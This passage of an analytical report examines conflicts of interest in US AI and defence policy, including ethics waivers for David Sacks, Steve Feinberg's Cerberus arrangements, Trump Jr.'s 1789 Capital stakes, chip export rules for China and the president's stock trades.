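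There is more evidence that the dispute was an ordinary quarrel over terms, at least at the start. The negotiations were polite, Hegseth wanted the same clause from every AI supplier, and a customer may refuse a product that comes with conditions. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces the dispute to a nonpolitical cause, the Pentagon's conflicted strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in AI systems. However, customers usually end such a quarrel by buying elsewhere. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin confirmed that it was free to choose one.

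Trump and Hegseth went beyond that on 27 February. Trump barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in defence and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth tried to cut it off from private customers, though his own lawyers could not find a statute that gave him the power to do so. These measures are much easier to explain as discipline than as a way of protecting military software. The later section 4713 designation is easier to defend, because it covers only Pentagon contracts and two appeals judges found good reasons for it.

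The Government Contractor (2026) points out that the executive branch has so much control over purchasing that a new president can cause suppliers serious trouble without new legislation. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce even Hegseth's unlawful ban by quietly declining to give new work to companies that ignored it. Other suppliers can see what happened to Anthropic and may accept the next demand without a dispute, which would leave no ruling or public record to examine.

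The threat of losing government contracts works better against companies that are easy to replace. When Trump threatened Musk's contracts in 2025, the government had no ready substitute for the SpaceX capsule that carries its astronauts. Hegseth, by contrast, told Amodei that he "had many other vendors to choose from". Competition among AI developers should protect the government from overcharging, but it also made one of them easier to punish.

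## Investors in and near office: David Sacks, Steve Feinberg and Donald Trump Jr.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work after a quarrel with officials, while some other suppliers have investors who are officials or members of the president's family. Ethics law treated three of these investors differently. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026, sold some of his holdings and received waivers for others. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, agreed to give up his stake in the private equity firm he co-founded, but was allowed to give it to his adult children. Donald Trump Jr. holds no office, so section 208, the conflict-of-interest statute, does not apply to him.

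### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies in the hope of selling them at a profit. He advised the White House as a special government employee, which allowed him to remain a partner at Craft. He had said he wanted to divide his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 260 weekdays in a year is 130, the most days the government may expect such an official to work. In September 2025 Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury opened an inquiry into whether he had worked more than 130 days, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Exceeding that number would not by itself be an offence, because the limit applies to the days the government expects in advance.

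The White House gave Sacks his first waiver, for cryptocurrency, on 5 March 2025. Warren set out its terms in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. Fortune (2025) reports that before he took the job, Sacks and Craft owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks held shares in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood.

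Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies through Craft. These stakes were hard to sell quickly and made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investment assets. He also kept money in two funds that had invested in crypto or might do so later. The White House accepted that his work could change the value of these holdings, but granted the waiver because it considered such a small part of his wealth "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect" his integrity.

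Sacks is a billionaire, so a small percentage of his assets can still be a large sum. If his investment assets were worth $1 billion, 3.8 per cent of them would be $38 million, more than 2,500 times the $15,000 of shares that an ordinary official may hold without a waiver. Outsiders can't work out the real sum, because his financial disclosure form is confidential.

The waiver covered only industry-wide rules, a limit that critics rarely mention. In a memo that The Lever quotes, White House counsel David Warrington cleared Sacks for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks still had to stay out of contracts with, and investigations of, any individual company he partly owned. But an adviser on national policy spends most of his time on industry-wide rules, so the limit probably restricted him little.

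The June 2025 waiver dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in companies that build the main AI models or run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also sold his stakes in Amazon and, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*, the chip start-up Groq. The White House again had to find that his remaining holdings were too small to affect his work before it could grant a waiver for them.

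*Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, cites public documents showing that Sacks and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. This count doesn't show what the investments were worth, and one successful stake could be worth more than all the others combined. The category is also broad, since almost any software company could claim a tie to AI in 2025. The sales removed the holdings that federal AI policy affects most directly. To judge what remained, the public would need the value of each large stake and a list of the decisions likely to change it.

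### The case against the Sacks waivers, and his reply

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". She thinks they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let him profit from his position.

Clark is right about the effect of a waiver, because an official who has one commits no crime by doing what section 208 otherwise forbids. Unlike a pardon, though, a waiver first requires disclosure and a written finding. Her criticism of the analysis is stronger than her claim about motive. The White House measured the crypto holdings mainly against Sacks's fortune, and a finding based on a percentage can be made without asking how much he could gain. Clark offered NPR no evidence that the lawyers meant to enrich him.

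Sacks responded on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He did miss large gains, since Groq signed a licensing agreement with Nvidia after he had sold. His sale of xAI also suggests that making money was not his only aim in AI policy. But he still has a financial interest in the shares he kept.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. This seems inconsistent with the March document. The White House consulted the office, but wrote that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. The White House also accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own holdings, which is why he needed a waiver. President Trump had fired the office's director about a month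 earlier.

Dozens of Sacks's friends in the technology business publicly defended him after *The New York Times* investigated his holdings. The Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff wrote that he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary", which praises Sacks's ability but does not answer questions about his holdings. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a strong opponent of Sacks on AI, also set the conflicts aside, telling NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment."

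The decision most relevant to the charge is the executive order of December 2025, in which Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sacks had argued for the idea several times before Trump agreed. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm also wanted the order, wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". If he is right, removing the patchwork helps start-ups, and Sacks's firm owned stakes in hundreds of them.

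Sacks had a financial interest in the order and worked for it, but nobody has shown that the interest was his reason. Investors with no government job also wanted the order, and he might well have given the same advice after selling everything. Under Section 208, his motive would not matter, because the law bars an official with a financial interest from taking part whatever his reasons. The White House waived that bar, so the public has to guess at his reasons.

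In 2026 Sacks gave up the adviser's post and became co-chair of the president's council of outside science advisers. If he serves there as a special government employee, section 208 still applies, but he could receive the waiver for members of formal advisory committees, which is easier to get.

Sacks seems to have kept his influence. In May 2026 Trump rejected a draft order on AI and security hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026), which by then called Sacks the "former AI czar", describes the version signed on 2 June as scaled back, with no new mandatory rules. It matters whether Sacks spoke as an official or as a private friend of the president, because he needed no waiver if he spoke only as a friend.

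### Feinberg's divestment from Cerberus

Feinberg co-founded Cerberus Capital Management in 1992 and ran it until he joined the Pentagon in 2025. ProPublica reports that he listed assets worth at least $2 billion. In his ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), he promised to give up every interest in the firm before he took office.

The agreement let him give his interests to trusts for his adult children or for charities instead of selling them to an outside buyer, on condition that he could not revoke the gift, that neither he nor his wife had a financial interest in the trusts, and that he was not a trustee. These conditions keep the trusts outside section 208, which does not cover the interests of adult children.

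The arrangement is lawful, but ethics experts told ProPublica that it undermines the purpose of the law. If the trusts received $1 billion of Cerberus interests and Pentagon orders then raised their value by 1 per cent, Feinberg's children would be $10 million richer. Feinberg could have approved those orders without breaking section 208, whereas an official with $20,000 of shares in the same supplier would have needed a waiver.

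Feinberg still has one tie to the trusts. They must pay the income tax on their earnings "on my behalf", which suggests that he could be liable for it himself. He therefore promised to stay out of any matter that would affect their ability or willingness to pay. That promise is much narrower than it might appear, because a contract could add millions to the value of a trust that already had no difficulty paying its taxes.

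Feinberg also remained a customer of Cerberus. The firm had handled his taxes and accounts for more than 25 years, and he arranged for it to continue until 15 April 2026 for "customary and reasonable fees". He and his wife stayed in its health plan at their own cost. In January 2026 the Pentagon approved an open-ended extension of the tax and accounting services. A Cerberus spokesperson told ProPublica that the services have nothing to do with investments and that ethics officials had approved them beforehand.

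Paying full price for bookkeeping doesn't let Feinberg profit when the bookkeeper's parent company wins a contract. The services matter more because they affect how long he must recuse himself. He promised to stay out of contracts and other specific matters in which Cerberus "or a related entity" is a party for one year after leaving the firm or for as long as it provides the services, whichever is longer. Extending the services therefore extended his recusal. Warren (2026) has asked him to cut every tie to Cerberus and to stay out of its affairs for his whole time in office. She needs both because most of this recusal would lapse if he only cut the tie. A separate rule for Pentagon officials would still keep him out of Cerberus's own contracts for two years after he left the firm, until 2027.

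The agreement's definitions may leave another gap. It uses "Cerberus" for the firm, its funds and related entities, and a separate term, "Portfolio Companies", for the businesses in which the funds invest. The recusal mentions only "Cerberus". An ethics lawyer might count a company that Cerberus owns outright as a related entity, but on a strict reading, Feinberg could work on such a company's contract once he had divested.

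### Cerberus companies in Golden Dome

The question matters in practice because of Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, for which the Pentagon has allocated up to $151 billion. By March 2026 it had given awards to more than 2,000 firms. ProPublica found that Cerberus owns or is the majority investor in at least four of them. None of the four is mainly an AI company. North Wind and Stratolaunch work on hypersonic flight, and Red River and NetCentrics provide computer and security services.

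Four firms out of 2,000 is weak evidence of favouritism. The awards give companies a place on a shared contract from which the Pentagon can later order, and a company may earn nothing from its place. The orders matter more, but the Pentagon has kept their value secret, citing national security.

Feinberg's role is also disputed. The Pentagon told ProPublica that he has no "direct responsibility for any Golden Dome acquisitions", but would not say whether he or his staff had met contractors. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he answers only to the deputy secretary, who is "the only official who can tell me, 'no'", as Warren quotes him. Both accounts can be true, because a deputy secretary who never chooses a supplier may still decide how much to spend on hypersonic testing, and therefore whether there is demand for what North Wind sells.

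Warren also objects to the former Cerberus managers whom Feinberg brought into the Pentagon, including George Kollitides, who leads the Pentagon's "deal team". Feinberg's recusal does not bind them. Each has his own ethics record, but a subordinate who worked for Feinberg at Cerberus would already know which companies it owns. In July, Warren again asked Feinberg whether he had sought any waivers and would keep to his recusal (Warren, 2026, *Follow Up Letter from Senator Warren to Stephen Feinberg on Golden Dome*).

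Two other matters involve Cerberus more directly than Golden Dome does. Ligado Networks, a satellite company backed by Cerberus, has been suing the Defense Department for $40 billion since 2023, and Groz (2026), in *Top Defense Official Could Reap Windfall From DOD Settlement*, reported that a settlement was near. If Feinberg divested as he promised, any windfall from Cerberus's stake would go to whoever now holds his interests, which may be the trusts. A later article, Groz (2026), *Top Pentagon Official Contracted Personal Lawyer to Handle Pentagon Minerals Deal*, concerns Alan Waldenberg, who manages Feinberg's personal trust, is Cerberus's lead outside lawyer and has also represented the Pentagon. A trust is meant to separate an official from his former property, and a lawyer who works for the trust, the firm and the department weakens that separation even if he keeps each client's information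 confidential.

Raw Story's *Trump’s billionaire Pentagon deputy defiant after he's confronted with corruption claims* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has paid $300 million to Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that has long worked with Cerberus. This is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, because a past business relationship is not a financial interest. Companies in financial trouble often hire such consultants, so a private equity firm would know several of them.

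No published evidence shows Feinberg steering a decision towards a Cerberus company. The decision most clearly tied to him is the August 2026 memo on funding Palantir. That memo may have been a poor way to choose a supplier, but his disclosures list no Palantir stake, and nothing else in them suggests that he stood to profit from it.

### Donald Trump Jr. and 1789 Capital

Trump Jr. became a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm in Palm Beach, days after his father won the 2024 election. Omeed Malik, a financier who backs Trump, and Christopher Buskirk, a strategist close to Vice President Vance, run the firm. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, puts its assets at about $150 million when Trump Jr. joined and more than $3 billion by August 2026. Axios' *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush* (2026) gives slightly higher figures for both.

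The firm has invested in several AI and defence companies that sell to the government. It backed SpaceX and xAI, which have since merged, and in June 2025 it joined a $2.5 billion funding round for the weapons maker Anduril, according to ION Analytics. It also invested in the AI chipmaker Cerebras. *The Washington Post* traced the federal money in an investigation reprinted in Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026). ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) later gave its own count.

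| Company | Business | Federal money reported | Government work before 1789 invested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | autonomous weapons | about $1.8 billion received since June 2025 | since 2019 | ABC News |
| Hadrian | automated factories | $900 million Navy commitment | not reported | Il Foglio |
| PsiQuantum | quantum computers | $100 million in proposed incentives | under President Biden | Il Foglio |
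| Perplexity | AI search | at least $1.6 million | not reported | Il Foglio |

The *Post* looked at 15 companies in which funds linked to Trump Jr. or his brother Eric had invested. The companies had received at least $3.2 billion since those investments, with another $3.1 billion in options for future work. SpaceX and Anduril received 97 per cent of the $3.2 billion. Both were large government suppliers before the Trump-linked funds invested, and would have won a lot of work anyway. The other 13 received $103 million and gained nearly $1.8 billion in long-term commitments.

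Ten of the 15 companies had done business with the government before the brothers invested. The other five won their first contracts afterwards, while the brothers' father was president. These five are a better test of favouritism than SpaceX. The Pentagon has been buying more from start-ups in general, a change that began under Biden, so the test requires knowing how often similar companies without a Trump investor won a first contract in the same months. The *Post* did not report such a comparison.

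Raskin thinks the firm's success can only come from political influence or advance information. He cites a return of about 200 per cent on its main fund, ten times the average for comparable firms. But his account of Anduril weakens his case, because the headset contract he describes was already public when 1789 invested. The administration moved that $22 billion contract for soldiers' headsets from Microsoft to Anduril in February 2025, and 1789 joined the funding round four months later. Raskin also mentions a $20 billion Army contract of March 2026. Most of that must be potential spending, because by October Anduril had received only about $1.8 billion from all the contracts it had won since June 2025.

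Trump Jr. could also make a company more valuable without any official action. When he became an investor in and adviser to Unusual Machines, a small drone maker, its share price doubled. Its chief executive told the *Post* that Trump Jr. had drawn attention and investors. A firm with such a partner may earn unusually high returns by getting into sought-after deals that other small firms cannot.

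Trump Jr. does not sit on 1789's investment committee, but he shares in the firm's profits as a partner. His spokesperson told the *Post* that Trump Jr. did not "interface with the Federal Government as part of his role" at the companies he backs or counsels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026). That statement does not rule out contact in other roles. Trump Jr. has said that he helped Defense Secretary Hegseth with appointments and looked for candidates who wanted to spend more on drones. He has invested in or advised several drone companies. He may sincerely think that the military needs more drones, as many defence experts do, but he was helping to choose Defense Department staff while he had money in its suppliers.

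No federal ethics rule forbade it, because he was not an official. A private citizen may also ask the government to help a company he partly owns. Clark doubts that Congress should ban presidents' relatives from such business, since so many companies seek federal contracts that the line would be hard to draw. She thinks the brothers should stay out of it by choice. She worries that an official might fear deciding against the family's interests. If so, the family would not need to ask for anything, and investigators would find no request.

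### The Vulcan loan and the Hadrian proposal

The best evidence of White House involvement concerns Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets and is not an AI company. In November 2025, about three months after 1789 took a stake in Vulcan, the Pentagon announced a $620 million loan to the company. Estimates of Vulcan's value then rose tenfold. ProPublica's *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan* (2026) reports that Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser and a friend of Trump Jr., requested the loan. One person involved recalled the message as "We have to get this done." A Pentagon official said the loan was the only one of dozens of deals under consideration that a top presidential aide had initiated.

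Navarro called the story fake news. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. never spoke to Navarro about Vulcan, and 1789 said it learned of the loan only when the public did. The Pentagon denied any preferential treatment.

If ProPublica's sources are right, the White House chose Vulcan and hurried the loan through, but their accounts don't establish why. American dependence on Chinese magnets is a serious problem and industrial policy is Navarro's job, which would explain his interest in magnets but not why he picked this company out of dozens. Messages between Navarro, Trump Jr. and 1789 from the months before the loan could show why. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that no evidence had surfaced of either brother misusing political connections for a company.

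The Pentagon is now considering a much larger loan, and this one does involve AI. *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reported in late November that Hadrian, which builds factories that use AI and robots to make precision parts, could receive $15 billion. The sum is nearly twice the company's estimated value and ten times the largest deal in the Pentagon's recent round of lending. Hadrian announced "major participation" by 1789 in its latest funding round, but the size of 1789's stake is unknown.

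*Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon disputes the figure and says the talks are at an early stage, and that Trump Jr.'s lawyer says his client played no part. Former defence officials worry that a lender that has put in twice what a company is worth can't easily let it fail, whoever the investors are. If the factories ran late, the Pentagon would have to either lose most of its money or lend more, and lending more would benefit 1789.

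This case could still be tested before the decision if the Pentagon published who proposed Hadrian, which other manufacturers it considered and how it set the amount. In November, Democrats told Trump Jr. to preserve records about his businesses, though the notice is not a finding of wrongdoing. They will be able to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January (Stevenson, 2026, *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats*).

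### What the disclosure records cover

Most senior officials must file public reports of their assets, debts, recent trades and outside positions. In March 2026, ProPublica put nearly 3,200 of these records into a database covering more than 1,500 Trump appointees, where readers can look up which companies an official had ties to. ProPublica's *Michael Obadal*, for example, shows that Trump's choice for under secretary of the Army had been a senior director at Anduril since January 2023. It doesn't show what he has since done about Anduril's Army contracts.

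The database has large gaps. Agencies did not provide records for about 1,200 people ProPublica asked about. Officials usually report values in broad ranges, and at least a dozen withheld the names of former clients. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, withheld more than 50 names, citing his profession's confidentiality rules.

Financial disclosure is least useful for arrangements like those of the three investors. Sacks's form is confidential, so the public can see only his waivers and the percentages in them. Feinberg's records are in the database, but officials do not report the holdings of adult children, and the public cannot see what the trusts buy or sell. Trump Jr. files no report at all. The public learns about his interests mostly from company announcements and from reporters who compare the dates of those announcements with contract data.

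## Nvidia, chip export controls and the president's stock trades

Unlike his son, President Trump has to report his trades. An account in his name bought shares in the chip designers Nvidia and AMD on 6 January 2026, a week before the Commerce Department made it easier for both companies to sell AI chips to China. Trump had already announced the change in December, so the timing of the purchases is less significant than it appears. In November 2026 he did Nvidia a more direct favour by helping its chief executive, Jensen Huang, get his job back while the Justice Department was investigating what the company knew about chip smuggling.

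### What the controls restrict

The most powerful AI chips have military uses, so companies need a government licence to export them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, works with other agencies to decide on licence applications, and investigates violations. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, and American suppliers then need a licence to sell controlled technology to that company.

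The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from having to publish proposed rules or invite comments on them. Companies can still press for changes, but no public file has to show what they asked for.

Chip export controls were tight when Trump took office. In its last week, the Biden administration increased the checks on chip factories and added Chinese and Singaporean companies to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025). It also published a framework that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration rescinded that framework (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

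For China, BIS kept a "presumption of denial" on chips like Nvidia's H200, so it would normally refuse a licence. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, as JD Supra reports. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial, on several conditions:

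- The exporter may send China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that those orders need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned users can't rent the chips remotely.

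If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that H200s that reach China from a third country do too.

The government raised its tariff on the same class of chips at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the requirement to test them in the United States brings them into the country, where the government can tax them. At 25 per cent, $10 billion of chips would bring in $2.5 billion. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists profit from the China sales among the aims of the policy. The government now loses revenue when it refuses a licence, which gives it a reason to approve sales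 that is unrelated to security.

### The argument for selling to China

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

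The strategic case came largely from Huang, who argued that if China can buy good but older American chips, it will stay dependent on them and have less reason to develop its own. He mostly persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Huang probably understands the chip market better than any official, but his company also had the most to gain if officials believed him.

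The argument depends on China buying the chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS issued the rule, noted that David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Chinese buyers turn it down, they don't become dependent on it, though few chips reach the Chinese military either. Large sales would give the strategy a chance to work, but its opponents fear such sales.

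### The president's trades

Roytburg (2026), in *How Trump’s ‘unusual’ brokerage account traded around his own market-moving decisions*, writes that Trump's report for the first three months of 2026 listed 3,642 transactions worth between $220 million and $750 million. The account made about 60 trades per trading day. Conflict-of-interest law exempts presidents, but earlier presidents since Lyndon Johnson had sold their holdings, put them in blind trusts, or kept to index funds and government bonds.

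The annual report released on 30 June contradicts journalists who, when the May report came out, described the share trading as new and wrote that the account had dealt almost entirely in bonds in 2025. In an August letter to Trump, Senator Warren's office (2026) cites an estimate of more than 14,000 stock trades in 2025.

The letter and NOTUS's *Trump Bought Corporations’ Stock as His Administration Boosted Their Business* (2026) compare the trades with official decisions. These are the main entries for Nvidia, AMD and Palantir:

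| Date | Trades in the president's account | Decision or event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | – | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to China |
| 6 January 2026 | Buys $500,000 to $1 million of Nvidia and $50,000 to $100,000 of AMD | – |
| 13 January | – | BIS issues the rule |
| 10 February | Buys $1 million to $5 million of Nvidia | Vice President Vance announces approval of 41,000 more Nvidia chips for Armenia |
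| February | Sells $1.1 million to $5.3 million of Palantir | Palantir reaches a billion-dollar agreement with the Department of Homeland Security |
| March | Buys roughly $200,000 to $500,000 of Palantir | – |
| 10 April | – | Trump praises Palantir on social media |
| 22 April | – | Palantir announces its $300 million Agriculture Department agreement |

Warren's office lists the purchases of 6 January first and writes that the administration announced the new policy a week later. But the policy had already been public for four weeks on 6 January, and any investor who followed the news could have bought Nvidia for the same reason. Beyond what was public, an insider would have known only the rule's exact terms and date. Trades from the weeks before 8 December would be much better evidence of whether anyone used advance information.

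The evidence from the Palantir entries is mixed. The Agriculture Department had announced in December 2025 that it planned to buy only from Palantir, so buying the stock in March did not require a tip about the April announcement. The account also sold far more Palantir stock than it bought that quarter, and it sold in the month of the Homeland Security agreement. Someone who knew the agreement was coming would have waited for it before selling. Trump's post of 10 April is more serious because it was his own act. He included the company's ticker symbol at the end of a bad week for its shares, and the price jumped within minutes. The account had been buying those shares a few weeks earlier.

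### Why the dates prove little

An account that trades this often will make many trades shortly before relevant announcements by coincidence. It bought Motorola Solutions stock nine times in the quarter's 61 trading days. If each purchase had fallen on a random day, the chance of at least one in the five trading days before any given announcement would have been 1 − (56/61)⁹, or about 54 per cent. The government makes many announcements that affect large companies, so a patient reader could match a trade to an announcement for almost any of these companies.

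Warren's office looked for purchases that came before good news, so its list leaves out badly timed trades. On 23 March, for example, the account bought Exxon Mobil, Chevron and other energy shares. Trump announced productive talks with Iran the same day, and energy shares fell.

The account also traded in batches. At least five of the letter's examples include a purchase on 10 February: Axon, Boeing, GE Aerospace, Motorola Solutions and Nvidia. That day the account also bought several software companies and sold at least $5 million each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These trades look like one large reshuffle of the portfolio, so the five examples should not count as five separate coincidences.

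This pattern fits the official explanation. The White House referred NOTUS to the Trump Organization, the family's company, which said that outside financial institutions have "sole and exclusive authority over all investment decisions". It said the institutions trade through automated systems, and that neither Trump nor his family takes part in the trades or is notified of them. A White House spokesman told Roytburg instead that a trust "managed by his children" holds the assets. When she asked about the difference, he told her to defer to the Trump Organization. Both statements can be true if the children chose the institutions and left the trading to them. The institutions' records could show whether anyone gave them instructions.

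Outside management doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though it is a good answer to the charge of insider trading. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Roytburg that Trump's lack of control over the account was "beside the point", because he controls the decisions that move prices. A blind trust would at least keep a president from knowing what he owns. Trump has been able to know that the account had bought Nvidia stock since he certified his report in May. Painter also warned that the report leaves out trades by the dozens of companies Trump controls.

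### Lutnick and the smuggling cases

Licences control little if buyers in other countries can pass the chips on to China. The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company. *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that investigators are examining whether it smuggled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

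Caputo and Curi, who spoke to six high-level sources, report that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 Trump approved action against suspected smuggling, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked why Commerce had not restricted Megaspeed, and the other officials present agreed with him. They took the question to Trump, who called Elon Musk and then told them, "Let's get it done." Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. Outside the Oval Office, he offered to "develop some options and come back". Six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

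A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. Musk supported the restrictions, but he was not a neutral adviser, because his company runs AI data centres and benefits if more chips stay in the United States.

Investigators inside the department give a similar account of 2025. One source says in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that cases "died inside Commerce". Dozens of investigations nearly stopped, and staff began passing them to the FBI, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Lutnick called the report "fake news".

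Both accounts rely on people who lost arguments with Lutnick and may want to blame him. Still, two different groups, cabinet-level officials and working investigators, describe the same kind of delay. The accounts do not establish his reason, and he may have sincerely feared Chinese retaliation, a legitimate concern for a commerce secretary. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics blame his ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Huang. The friendship would not have disqualified him from Nvidia matters under Section 208.

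One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier met Trump privately and changed the president's mind about the limits. If that is right, Trump shares responsibility for the delay, because he had the final say and could have insisted on his first decision.

Huang's later testimony complicates the idea that Lutnick was shielding Nvidia's sales. He told Congress that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, though he said he did not know why. Restricting Megaspeed in 2026 would therefore have cost Nvidia little or no direct business with Megaspeed, but it could have drawn attention to the chips the company already had. *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Evans, 2026) reports that Commerce was planning to add Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, at least ten months after Nvidia's decision.

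### Huang's departure and return

Jensen Huang lost his job for 11 days over the Megaspeed case. American intelligence officials suspected that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive with whom he had had an affair, was working for China. In early November, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. He resigned on 12 November, and the company gave no reason. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

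Nvidia's board at first rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention*. On 17 November the new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that Nvidia did not intend to reinstate him.

Trump had said the day before that he "would not mind" Huang's return. Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Trump decided to help Huang despite the concerns of his national security agencies. He asked Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board, and on Sunday 22 November he publicly urged the directors to reinstate Huang. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Trump also joined a board meeting by telephone.

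The directors voted unanimously on 23 November to bring Huang back. Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" that made it confident his return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials or describe what they knew.

Trump and Huang give different accounts of how the assurances to Nvidia's board came about. Trump told CNBC that the board "did ask for assurance", and that his administration gave it "at least with everything we know". He also said that Huang "did nothing wrong", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*. Huang testified that Vance had called him to offer the assurances, and that he then told the directors the administration was willing to speak to them. In Huang's version, the government volunteered its help before the directors sought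 it, and the board may have asked only after hearing of the offer.

Ann Lipton, who teaches corporate law at the University of Colorado, thinks the assurances made the reinstatement inevitable. Directors can be personally liable if they ignore signs of wrongdoing, and she told Rogelberg that they had needed Huang to leave because of this danger. Once the government had told them that he was not a security risk, they could defend his return by saying they had relied on that assurance. Trump did not promise them immunity, and his statements did not bind any court.

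The Justice Department was also investigating what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reportedly examining the company's accounts. A Justice Department official said on 30 November that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That may be correct, but any prosecutor who later finds evidence will have to contradict the president. The assurance also covered only part of what the board had to consider. Less than two weeks after reinstating Huang, Nvidia told the SEC that its investigation into his actions had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, and it delayed its quarterly filings.

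Officials publicly cited economic concerns for the intervention in CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), and the White House said, "We have to protect our geniuses". Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, and its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the day Huang returned, so investors evidently agreed that he mattered. But the company had made itself unusually dependent on him, with no clear succession plan and up to 60 people reporting to him directly. If the board had made ordinary preparations for his departure, Trump would have had less reason to intervene.

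Trump's account may have gained too. It bought a total of between $1.5 million and $6 million of Nvidia shares on 6 January and 10 February. If it still held them, and they were worth about what it had paid, a 30 per cent rise would have added between $450,000 and $1.8 million. The first-quarter report cannot show whether it still held them. Gains of that size seem an unlikely motive for a billionaire president to ignore his security agencies, and the effect on the stock market is a more plausible one.

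### What Huang told Congress

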